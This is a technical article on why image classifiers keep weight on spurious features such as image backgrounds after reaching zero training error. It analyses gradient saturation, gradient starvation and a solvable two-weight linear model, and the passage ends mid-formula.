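# Loss saturation after zero training error and the persistence of spurious-feature weights

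## Spurious features, groups and the difference between zero error and zero loss

A spurious correlation is a pattern that occurs with the right answer in a training set but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Neural network classifiers easily learn such patterns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) notes that most of the "butterfly" photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection, also show flowers, and that networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in their X-ray scans. A network that relies on such a pattern does well on new data from the same source but fails on data where the pattern doesn't hold.

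Why a network keeps a spurious pattern after learning something better is a separate question from why it learns the pattern in the first place. One explanation is that the learning signal from the training loss fades once the network classifies every training example correctly, so the weight already placed on the spurious pattern stays where it is. To judge this explanation, we need a concrete task, a few definitions and a careful account of how the loss behaves after training error reaches zero.

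### Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cropped birds out of an existing photograph collection and placed each one on a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

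The bird is the core feature here, the property that defines the label and stays predictive when the data shift. The background is the spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right.

The two classes and two backgrounds combine to form four groups. In the majority groups, the spurious feature agrees with the label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the minority groups it disagrees. The correlation strength, p, is the share of training examples in which they agree, which is 0.95 for Waterbirds.

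CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the other common test dataset. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender. The correlation between the two occurs naturally in the photographs. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) give the counts for both datasets in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*.

| Dataset | Group | Spurious feature agrees with label | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
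|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | yes | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | no | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | no | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | yes | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | no | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | yes | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | yes | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
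| CelebA | Blond man | no | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

CelebA fits the definitions badly. If "female" is paired with "blond", gender agrees with the label in only 55% of the training images, and non-blond women count as a minority even though they are the largest group. Gender predicts the label reliably only for men, because 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with about 24% of the women. LaBonte and colleagues instead define the minority as the smaller group within each class, which picks out blond men among the blond and, by a small margin, non-blond men among the rest. Under either definition, blond men are the group that a gender shortcut really hurts, so "minority" on CelebA is best read as meaning them.

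### What plain training minimises, and what it hides

Plain training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Every image counts equally, whatever its group, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the sum. A network can misclassify all of them with little effect on its average accuracy. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all combinations of class and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, where researchers weight the test groups by their share of the training set when computing the average, a classifier that identified the background perfectly and used nothing else would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group.

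Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, in the standard way on both datasets. On Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, it reached 94.8% and 41.1%. The worst group in the CelebA test set, blond men, has only 180 images, of which the network classified 74 correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is nearly four percentage points, so small changes in a CelebA worst-group curve may be noise.

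In the same runs, training accuracy on the worst group was 100% for Waterbirds and 99.9% for CelebA. The Waterbirds network classified all 56 of its training waterbirds on land correctly, but got four in ten wrong in its weakest group at test. A network can do this by memorisation, which means fitting a training example through details peculiar to it instead of through the core feature. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the word informally to describe large networks that had zero training error on the smallest groups and their highest test error on those same groups. Those networks were trained with extra weight on the minority groups.

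### Zero error comes long before zero loss

Training need not stop when a network has fitted everything. Take a two-class task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the score for the positive class minus the score for the negative one. The margin of an example is

m = y · f(x)

that is, the score of the correct class minus that of the other. A positive margin means a correct classification. Binary cross-entropy, the usual training loss, turns the margin into a probability for the correct class, 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and takes the negative logarithm:

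ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but it stays above zero at every finite margin.

Training error is much cruder than loss because it only counts the examples whose margins are not positive. An image with a margin of 0.01 counts as correct, but its loss is 0.688, about the same as for a 50/50 guess. Zero training error therefore only requires every margin to be positive, whereas zero loss would require every margin to be infinite.

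Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) make this exact for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the loss has a lower limit of zero that no finite weights attain, and the gradient is not exactly zero at any finite weights. There is always room to improve because, once all the margins are positive, doubling every weight doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example without changing any prediction. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the weights and all the margins to infinity.

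They also trained a convolutional network for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At epoch 2,000 the training error was 0% and the training loss was about 0.0001. At epoch 4,000 the error was still 0%, but the loss had dropped to 0.00003 and the norm of the weights had grown slowly, from 25.9 to 27.5. Error on held-out images hardly changed, going from 8.92% to 8.9%.

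This stretch of training has a name. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call it the terminal phase: it starts at the epoch where training error first vanishes, and from then on the error stays effectively at zero while the loss keeps falling. They describe training through it as standard modern practice. For most of their datasets they date its start from 99.9% training accuracy, since mislabelled images can keep a network from ever reaching 100%. (Waterbirds has some wrong labels too.)

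Most practitioners add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the loss. The penalty stops the weights from growing forever, so the margins settle at finite values. But the Waterbirds and CelebA networks with near-perfect training accuracy were trained with a penalty of standard strength, and their training loss still came close to zero.

### Three senses in which a spurious feature can persist

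"The network still has the spurious feature" can mean several things, and the experiments in this field measure different ones. In an image classifier, all the layers but the last turn the image into a list of numbers, called the representation. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score.

The weakest sense is decodability, which means that the background can be predicted from the representation. To test for it, researchers freeze the representation and train a new linear classifier on it to predict the background instead of the bird. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) did this for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and could predict the background with about 91% accuracy even in the worst group. Across many architectures, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make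 the background easier or harder to decode, while training on CelebA made gender harder to decode in many of the networks.

Decodability is poor evidence that a feature got stuck during training, because most of it is already present in the ImageNet weights these networks start from. A decent general-purpose image network can distinguish a forest from a lake and one kind of bird from another. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer on group-balanced images, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised that to only 92.9%.

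A network can represent a feature without using it in its predictions, if the last layer gives that feature no weight. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only the final linear layer, usually on group-balanced data. In one comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a Waterbirds network with standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, had 90.6% before retraining and 90% after. Nearly all of the standard network's deficit therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features, rather than from the features themselves.

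The argument about fading learning signals, here called the freezing claim, predicts that this last-layer weight on the spurious feature stops moving because the gradient from the examples that could correct it has nearly vanished. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) report a result that looks just like this in *Complexity Matters*. They trained small networks on artificial data in which they controlled both features, and found that the spurious feature stayed in the representation after the network had learned the core feature well. The last-layer weights on that feature also stayed stable, especially when the correlation was strong.

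A user of the classifier notices only the effect on predictions, which Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrate most clearly. Their ResNet-50, trained on Waterbirds at the usual 95% correlation, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested the same network on the birds against a uniform grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but the original backgrounds still lowered its worst-group accuracy by about twenty points.

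The weight a network gives a spurious feature does not by itself determine how many errors the feature causes. Suppose the bird adds c to an image's margin, and the background adds s when it agrees with the label and subtracts s when it disagrees. (This is a fair approximation on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores for an image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.) With c = 5 and s = 2, majority images have a margin of 7 and minority images a margin of 3, so every prediction is correct even though the background has weight. A test bird that is hard to make out might have c = 1, which gives it a margin of −1 over the wrong background, and the network misclassifies it. If further training raises the bird's contribution from 1 to 3 and leaves s unchanged, the margin becomes 1 and the error disappears, so worst-group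 accuracy rises with no change in the spurious weight.

Worst-group accuracy reflects spurious weights only through their effect on predictions, and other factors also affect it. Sagawa and colleagues point out in the 2020 study that groups in real datasets can differ in ways unrelated to the spurious feature, such as the amount of label noise. The training data may also contain too few waterbirds in forests for the network to recognise new ones. A flat or falling accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that spurious weights have frozen, and a rising curve is weak evidence against this.

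It is unclear whether the weight on the spurious feature stays constant, shrinks or grows after a network has learned the core feature and fits every training example. The stable weights in the artificial data of Qiu and colleagues suggest that it stays constant. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that it may grow late in training, because under several methods that reweight the data, worst-group accuracy decayed over long runs while the core feature remained as decodable as before. Even a spurious weight that stays constant loses influence on the output if the core weight keeps growing after zero error. The answer depends on how strongly an example still changes the spurious weight once the network has fitted that example.

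## How the gradient of a fitted example vanishes, and why that might freeze spurious weights

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, so a training example's influence depends on how steeply its loss still falls as its margin grows. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss, ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), with respect to the margin gives

dℓ/dm = −1/(1 + exp(m))

The gradient is negative because a larger margin lowers the loss. Its size is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class, so an image correctly classified with 99% confidence has a gradient of size 0.01.

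| Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Once the margin m exceeds about 3, the loss and the gradient are both close to exp(−m), and each further unit of margin divides them by about 2.7. About 11,000 examples at a margin of 10 have as much combined influence as one example that lies on the decision boundary, where the margin is 0. An example is saturated when its margin is so large that its loss and gradient are close to zero.

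Saturation under cross-entropy has no sharp starting point, because a fitted example's influence on training fades gradually. The hinge loss, by contrast, falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on, so examples past that margin drop out of training entirely. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the hinge loss lets a network solve a classification task much faster than cross-entropy, because its gradient stays strong even when the network has nearly solved the task.

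To get from margins to the spurious weight, recall the simple model in which a core contribution c and a spurious contribution s give majority examples a margin of c + s and minority examples a margin of c − s. Raising s slightly helps every majority example and hurts every minority example by the same amount. With correlation strength p, gradient descent therefore changes s in proportion to

p/(1 + exp(c + s)) − (1 − p)/(1 + exp(c − s))

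The first term, the majority pull, raises the spurious weight, and the second, the minority pull, lowers it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses the same difference in an idealised model of a single neuron.

### The freezing argument

The argument that spurious weights freeze has five premises:

1. When the network first classifies every training example correctly, the spurious weight is large.
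2. Only minority examples push it down.
3. The minority examples saturate, so their push fades to almost nothing.
4. Nothing else pushes the weight down.
5. The leftover weight causes errors on test data.

In the simple model, majority examples can only raise s and minority examples can only lower it, whatever their margins. An example with a large margin also has a small gradient. These facts follow from arithmetic, but whether and how soon the minority examples of a real dataset reach large margins has to be measured, as does the size of the spurious weight when training error reaches zero. A network that learned both features together might have little spurious weight to remove.

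Most practical training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at every step regardless of the loss, so a spurious weight is still pushed down after the loss gradient vanishes. The effect is small: in the simple model, a penalty with coefficient 0.0001 pulls on a spurious weight of 2.94 with a force of about 0.0003. But this pull doesn't fade as examples saturate, so late in training it can exceed the pull of the minority examples. Weight decay also shrinks the core weight, so its net effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

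The grey-background experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is good evidence that the spurious weight does harm at test time on Waterbirds. But the experiment covers only one trained network, and we can't tell from it why the weight was still there.

### Gradient starvation

The freezing argument grew out of the idea of "gradient starvation", a term Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined for cases in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a theory of why networks trained with cross-entropy rely on so few features.

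In the gradient, an example's contribution to every weight, including the weights of features the network hasn't learned yet, is multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the example's margin. If one easy feature gives the example a large margin, this factor becomes tiny, and the example no longer contributes much to learning other features.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with the "two moons" task, where a network must separate two crescents of points in a plane. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on two versions of the data. In the first, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. For the second, they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line fits through a gap of 0.1 between the crescents. The network then reached a negligible loss using the horizontal coordinate alone, and its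 boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and several other standard changes all failed to produce the curved boundary. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, did produce it.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another, which they call gradient starvation, if making the first stronger in the data lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens in a linearised network with weight decay and two coupled features of unequal strength. The theorem compares solutions at the end of training, so it doesn't imply that any weight stops changing before training ends.

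Starvation and freezing also concern different features. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network studies a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, so it doesn't need to learn chess. They see the problem as the failure to learn chess, not the learning of the arrows. The freezing claim is about a network that has learned chess and still follows the arrows. Waterbirds is closer to this second case, because the network can already tell the birds apart and its last layer still gives weight to the background.

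Waterbirds also differs from the chess book and the two-moons task, where the easy feature is right on every training example. Its training set has 240 images in which the background points to the wrong class, and a network that used only the background would misclassify all of them, with gradients close to 1. Relying on the background can therefore slow the learning of the core feature but can't stop it. Qiu and colleagues calculate that once the spurious feature has its best weight, the gradient for the core feature is 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without a spurious correlation. At p = 0.95 that is 19%, so the core feature is initially learned at about a fifth of the normal rate.

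When minority examples are rarer, starvation can be nearly total. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for a two-layer network whose core feature is XOR (whether two binary inputs differ) and whose spurious feature is a single third input. If the minority share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even with roughly enough data to learn XOR on its own. Large margins on the majority examples slow the growth of the spurious weight, but the core feature stays suppressed.

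The freezing argument applies only after a network has overcome gradient starvation, when either the core feature or memorisation has raised the minority margins above zero. The gradient that would have reduced the spurious weight then fades.

### A snapshot at 95% correlation

We can check the argument by calculating the two pulls for p = 0.95 and a spurious-feature contribution of s = 2.94. Qiu and colleagues show that this value, log(p/(1 − p)), is the best one for a classifier that uses only the spurious feature, so it is a natural estimate of the weight a network has built up before it learns the core feature. We then hold s fixed and increase the core feature's contribution, c.

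| Core margin (c) | Majority margin | Minority margin | Majority pull (up) | Minority pull (down) | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.94 | −0.94 | 0.0067 | 0.036 | 0.029 down |
| 6 | 8.94 | 3.06 | 0.00012 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 down |
| 10 | 12.94 | 7.06 | 0.0000023 | 0.000043 | 0.000041 down |

Without a core feature, the majority and minority pulls cancel when the spurious weight reaches 2.94, so it settles there. Once the core feature contributes, the majority pull fades faster than the minority pull, and the net effect is to reduce the spurious weight. The network still misclassifies the minority examples at c = 2. Training error reaches zero only when c passes 2.94, so the freezing argument applies only to the last two rows of the table.

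In those rows the net push on the spurious weight is still downward. At c = 6 the minority pull is 18 times the majority pull, even though only one in twenty examples is from the minority. But the push is about 14 times weaker than at c = 2, and by c = 10 it is another 52 times weaker. With a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand steps starting from c = 6 would reduce a spurious weight of 2.94 by at most 0.21. A researcher who watched that weight for a few hundred steps could easily conclude that it had stopped changing.

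The core weight also slows down. Both groups push it up, with a combined push of 0.0024 at c = 6, while the downward push on the spurious weight is 0.0021. If the two features have the same scale, the core weight grows about as fast as the spurious weight shrinks. Saturation therefore doesn't specifically protect the spurious weight in this model, and the final values of the two weights depend on their whole path after zero error.

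Now suppose c is only 2, but the network has also memorised details peculiar to each minority image that add 6 to its margin. The minority margin is then 5.06 and the minority pull drops to 0.0003, while the majority pull is still 0.0067. Every training example is fitted, but the net push on the spurious weight is now upwards. So if the minority examples saturate before the majority does, the spurious weight grows instead of staying where it is.

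The choice of optimiser also matters, because a small gradient doesn't always produce a small step. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a gradient that has slowly shrunk a thousandfold can still produce a step of ordinary length. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that the steps shrink only when gradients become comparable to a small constant in Adam's formula. With the constant at its default value of 10⁻⁸, this happens at a margin of about 18. The freezing argument is much more plausible for ordinary gradient descent, where the step shrinks along with the gradient.

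### A low average loss can hide an unsaturated minority

The average training loss is a poor guide to saturation when the minority is small. Suppose a network trained on CelebA has an average loss of 0.001. If every image had that loss, every margin would be about 6.9 and every gradient about 0.001, and we could fairly call the training set saturated.

The loss need not be spread evenly, however. If every image had practically zero loss except the 1,387 images of blond men (0.85% of the training set), those images could have an average loss of 0.117. An image with that loss has a margin of about 2.1 and a gradient of 0.11, more than a hundred times the gradient under an even spread. Even the group average can be misleading, because the same total loss could come from 235 images exactly on the decision boundary and 1,152 that are fully saturated.

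An example's gradient is never larger than its loss, so in the simple model the minority's combined contribution to the gradient can't exceed the average loss, here 0.001. A low average loss therefore means that the spurious weight moves slowly under ordinary gradient descent, but the examples that could correct the weight may not have saturated. Only losses or margins for each group can establish whether they have.

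### When the gradient is exactly zero

In exact arithmetic the gradient of a fitted example never reaches zero, but rounding can make it zero on a computer. Classifiers usually have one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. Standard software first subtracts the largest score from all of them. For a correctly classified example in a two-class task, the sum is then 1 + exp(−m), where m is the difference between the two scores. When exp(−m) is too small to change the 1 it is added to, the computed sum and the probability of the correct class are both exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for that class's score are exactly 0.

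Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this Softmax Collapse. They state that adding anything below 2⁻²³ to 1 has no effect in 32-bit arithmetic, which would put the collapse at a margin of 15.9. Barron and colleagues give 16.6, which is more accurate. The gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number is 2⁻²³, but computers normally round to the nearest number, so only additions smaller than about half that gap disappear. The threshold is 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

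Prieto and colleagues show that this can stop a network from learning. They trained small networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113, a task on which networks often fit the training examples long before they get new ones right. With a training set of the right size, accuracy on new examples began to rise and then stalled when the collapse set in, and it stalled earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero by hand had a very similar effect. These are the clearest experiments on vanished gradients halting a network that already fits its training data, but they tested whether a network could learn a general rule, not whether it could unlearn a spurious one.

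Even a collapsed example keeps some influence. Barron and colleagues point out that only the gradient for the correct class's score rounds to zero, while the gradients for the other scores stay nonzero up to a margin of about 88. Rounding can also disrupt training rather than just stop it. In one of their tasks, trained with Adam and no weight decay, test accuracy rose to 61% and then fell to 23% when margins reached the 32-bit threshold, because Adam had scaled up the few gradients that came back. With a mathematically equivalent loss that avoids the rounding error, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

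Rounding is unlikely to explain much about ordinary image classifiers trained in 32-bit arithmetic. After 4,000 epochs, the training loss of Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network corresponded to a typical margin of only about 10. The bfloat16 threshold is much easier to reach, since the loss there is still 0.004, but it matters only if the software computes the loss itself in bfloat16. The majority examples would also cross it first. In the snapshot at c = 6, the majority margin of 8.94 is past the threshold and the minority margin of 3.06 is not, so rounding would weaken the majority gradient, which maintains the spurious weight, and leave the opposing minority gradient intact.

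## What a linear model does after it has fitted every example

In the snapshot calculation, we held the spurious weight fixed while raising the core contribution. In a real run, both weights change at once, and each affects how fast the other can change. For a linear classifier with one core input and one spurious input, we can solve for both weights exactly, from the first step to arbitrarily long training. The spurious weight stops changing, as the freezing argument predicts, but for a reason other than vanishing gradients.

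### Two weights, solved exactly

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduce the problem to four data points. The label y is +1 or −1. The core input always equals y, while the spurious input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The classifier's score is c times the core input plus s times the spurious input, so the margin is c + s for majority examples and c − s for minority examples, as before.

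The algebra is easiest with the exponential loss, exp(−m), which is almost the same as cross-entropy once the margin m is large. The average loss is then

L = p · exp(−(c + s)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(c − s))

We also replace gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps. Time t then stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to t = 100. Both weights start at zero and change at these rates:

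dc/dt = p · exp(−(c + s)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(c − s))

ds/dt = p · exp(−(c + s)) − (1 − p) · exp(−(c − s))

The only difference is a sign, because minority examples push the core weight up and the spurious weight down. Adding the two equations leaves an equation for c + s alone, and subtracting them leaves one for c − s alone. Each is easy to integrate:

c + s = ln(1 + 2pt)

c − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

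So each group's margin grows independently of the other group. The minority margin grows more slowly because the minority has fewer examples. At p = 0.95, the majority is 19 times as large, so the minority margin at time t equals the majority margin at time t/19. Since margins grow with the logarithm of time, the minority margin trails by a fixed gap of ln 19, or 2.94.

The spurious weight is half the gap between the two margins. This gap tends to 2.94, so the weight tends to 1.47. Both margins are positive from the first instant, so training error is zero throughout the run.

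### Why the spurious weight stops

We can see what stops the spurious weight by taking a common factor out of its equation:

ds/dt = exp(−c) · [p · exp(−s) − (1 − p) · exp(s)]

The factor exp(−c) is the effect of saturation. It shrinks as the core weight grows, and it weakens the majority pull and the minority pull equally, so it can't change which of them is stronger. That depends only on the bracket, which is zero at

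s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

The balance point is the spurious weight at which the majority and minority pulls cancel, and it is 1.47 at p = 0.95. Below this point the majority pull is stronger, so the weight rises, and above it the minority pull is stronger, so the weight falls.

In proving their main theorem on gradient descent, Nagarajan and colleagues derive the same balance point for a classifier with any number of core inputs. In that case, an average over the core contributions of all the examples replaces exp(−c). This average is a common factor only if the core inputs have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, which the theorem assumes.

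Under the exponential loss, the balance point for the spurious weight is 1.47, half the 2.94 that applies under cross-entropy when the core feature contributes nothing. As the core weight grows, cross-entropy behaves increasingly like the exponential loss, and its balance point falls from 2.94 to 1.47. A network that learns the core feature late can therefore start with too much spurious weight, and small gradients then delay the removal of the excess.

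The table shows how the two weights change at p = 0.95. We calculated the numbers ourselves from the formulas above. The spurious share is the spurious feature's contribution to the output divided by the core feature's, here s/c.

| Time (t) | Core weight (c) | Spurious weight (s) | Spurious share | Push on c | Net push on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.073 | 0.023 |
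| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.0095 | 0.00043 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.00099 | 0.0000047 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.0001 | 0.000000047 |

In this model, the spurious weight rises towards the balance point and never falls. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as exp(−c), and at p = 0.95 it is about 2.06 · exp(−c) once c is large. By t = 1,000 the weight is within 0.005 of its final value.

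At that time, the gradient on the core weight is about 210 times the net gradient on the spurious weight. Saturation can't explain the difference, because both weights receive gradients from the same saturated examples. The net gradient on the spurious weight is small because the majority and minority examples each contribute about 0.0005 with opposite signs, so their contributions almost cancel.

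If we deleted the majority examples at t = 1,000, only the minority gradient would act on the spurious weight, which would drop from 1.47 to 1.12 by t = 2,000. With the majority examples in place, the weight rises by 0.002 over the same period. The minority gradient is therefore still large enough to reduce the weight by about a quarter, but the majority gradient prevents this.

Saturation still matters because it slows the response to any such change. After the deletion, the spurious weight would not reach zero until t = 19,000. If a researcher removed the cause of the spurious weight late in training and checked soon afterwards, most of the weight would remain.

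Cross-entropy changes the details slightly. If we solve the same model with that loss, the spurious weight rises to about 1.52 near t = 100 and then drifts back towards 1.47. By t = 3,600 the two losses give nearly the same spurious share, 0.201 for cross-entropy and 0.200 for the exponential loss. In their proof of the cross-entropy theorem, Nagarajan and colleagues cap the spurious weight at the balance point, but the printed fraction is inverted. Even the corrected cap is a little too low, though this doesn't affect the long-run rate.

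### The share falls with the logarithm of time

Both groups push the core weight up, so it has no balance point, and only saturation slows its growth. In this model the core weight grows at a rate equal to the average loss, which is close to 1/t late in training, so the weight grows like ln t. At p = 0.95 it is about ln t − 0.83.

The spurious share is then a constant divided by a logarithm:

s/c ≈ 1.47/(ln t − 0.83)

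It goes to zero, but extremely slowly. It reaches 0.2 at a t of about 3,600, 0.1 at about 5.7 million, and 0.05 at about 14 trillion. With a learning rate of 0.1, these times correspond to about 36,000, 57 million, and 140 trillion steps.

The correlation strength greatly affects these times because it sets the balance point, and the core weight has to grow to a multiple of that point. We also calculated these numbers ourselves.

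| Correlation strength (p) | Balance point | Time until share is 0.2 | Time until share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 13 | 270 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 390 | 98,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 3,600 | 5.7 million |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 490,000 | 48 billion |

A training run of ordinary length is enough to make the spurious feature unimportant at p = 0.75, but no practical run is long enough at p = 0.99. The gradients shrink at about the same rate in both cases, since the loss is close to 1/t whatever the value of p. The two pulls sustain different amounts of spurious weight, however.

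If the hard-to-see test bird from the earlier example has a core input only 0.15 of the usual size, its margin over the wrong background is 0.15c − s. The classifier gets the bird right once this margin is positive, which requires a spurious share below 0.15. By our calculation, this happens near t = 42,000. Between t = 1,000 and that point, the spurious weight rises by less than 0.005, while the core weight grows from 6.1 to 9.8.

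Vanishing gradients do harm here by slowing the growth of the core weight. If the core weight had kept growing at its t = 10 rate, it would have reached 9.8 by about t = 120.

Since the loss is close to 1/t, we can also estimate the spurious share from the loss. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a share of about 0.24, and a loss of 0.0001 to about 0.18. Soudry and colleagues recorded a drop in loss between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 of their CIFAR-10 run. In the two-weight model at p = 0.95, the same drop would lower the spurious share only from 0.176 to 0.154. CIFAR-10 has no planted spurious feature and a deep network need not follow this formula, but the comparison suggests that doubling an already long run would reduce the spurious share very little.

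### The classifier that training approaches

The two-weight model is a special case of a general theorem. Soudry and colleagues consider any training set that a linear classifier can fit perfectly, and losses whose gradients fade exponentially, as those of cross-entropy do. They prove that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size gives

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where w(t) is the vector of all the weights. The vector ŵ is the max-margin classifier, the one that separates the training data with the largest smallest margin for its norm. To find it, take all the weight vectors that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and choose the shortest. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than ln(ln t).

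Because of the exponential in the loss, examples with smaller margins contribute more to the gradient. As the weights grow, the differences between margins grow too, and the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Training therefore keeps adding to the weights in a direction that increases those margins, and the initial weights matter less and less.

In the two-weight model, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious input zero weight. A margin of at least 1 requires c + s ≥ 1 on majority examples and c − s ≥ 1 on minority examples. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions has c = 1 and s = 0. This holds for every p below 1, because the conditions depend on which kinds of example the training set contains, not how many of each.

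So the classifier converges to one that doesn't use the spurious feature, even though the spurious weight rises to 1.47 and stays there. This is possible because the theorem is about the direction of the weight vector, meaning the ratio of the weights. The core weight is in the growing term ŵ · ln t, while the whole spurious weight is in the bounded remainder ρ(t), which becomes negligible by comparison without getting any smaller.

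Soudry and colleagues also prove that, for almost every dataset, the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. They conclude that the loss may have to become exponentially small before the classifier gets close to the max-margin direction, and that this can explain why continued training helps even when the loss is already tiny.

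The theorem assumes a linear classifier and no weight decay, which matters for practical runs. Soudry and colleagues also point out that another optimiser, such as Adam, can lead to a different limit. The limit isn't always as harmless as in the four-point dataset. The max-margin classifier itself uses the spurious feature when the core feature is harder to fit on the many majority examples than on the few minority ones, a condition Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew.

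### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues use "statistical skew" for the other way a spurious correlation can mislead training. Here the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent relies on it for a very long time because majority examples outnumber minority ones. The 1/ln t rate of Soudry and colleagues holds for any separable dataset and doesn't depend on p. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know how the strength of the correlation affects the rate.

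Their theorem covers tasks they call easy to learn. In these tasks, the core features determine the label, and their distribution is the same in training and testing. The spurious feature takes two values, has its own input, and is independent of the core features given the label. The training set must also have the same distribution of core features in both groups. The classifier starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the exponential loss.

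Under these conditions they prove that, late in training and up to constant factors, the spurious share lies between

ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t

and

ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t

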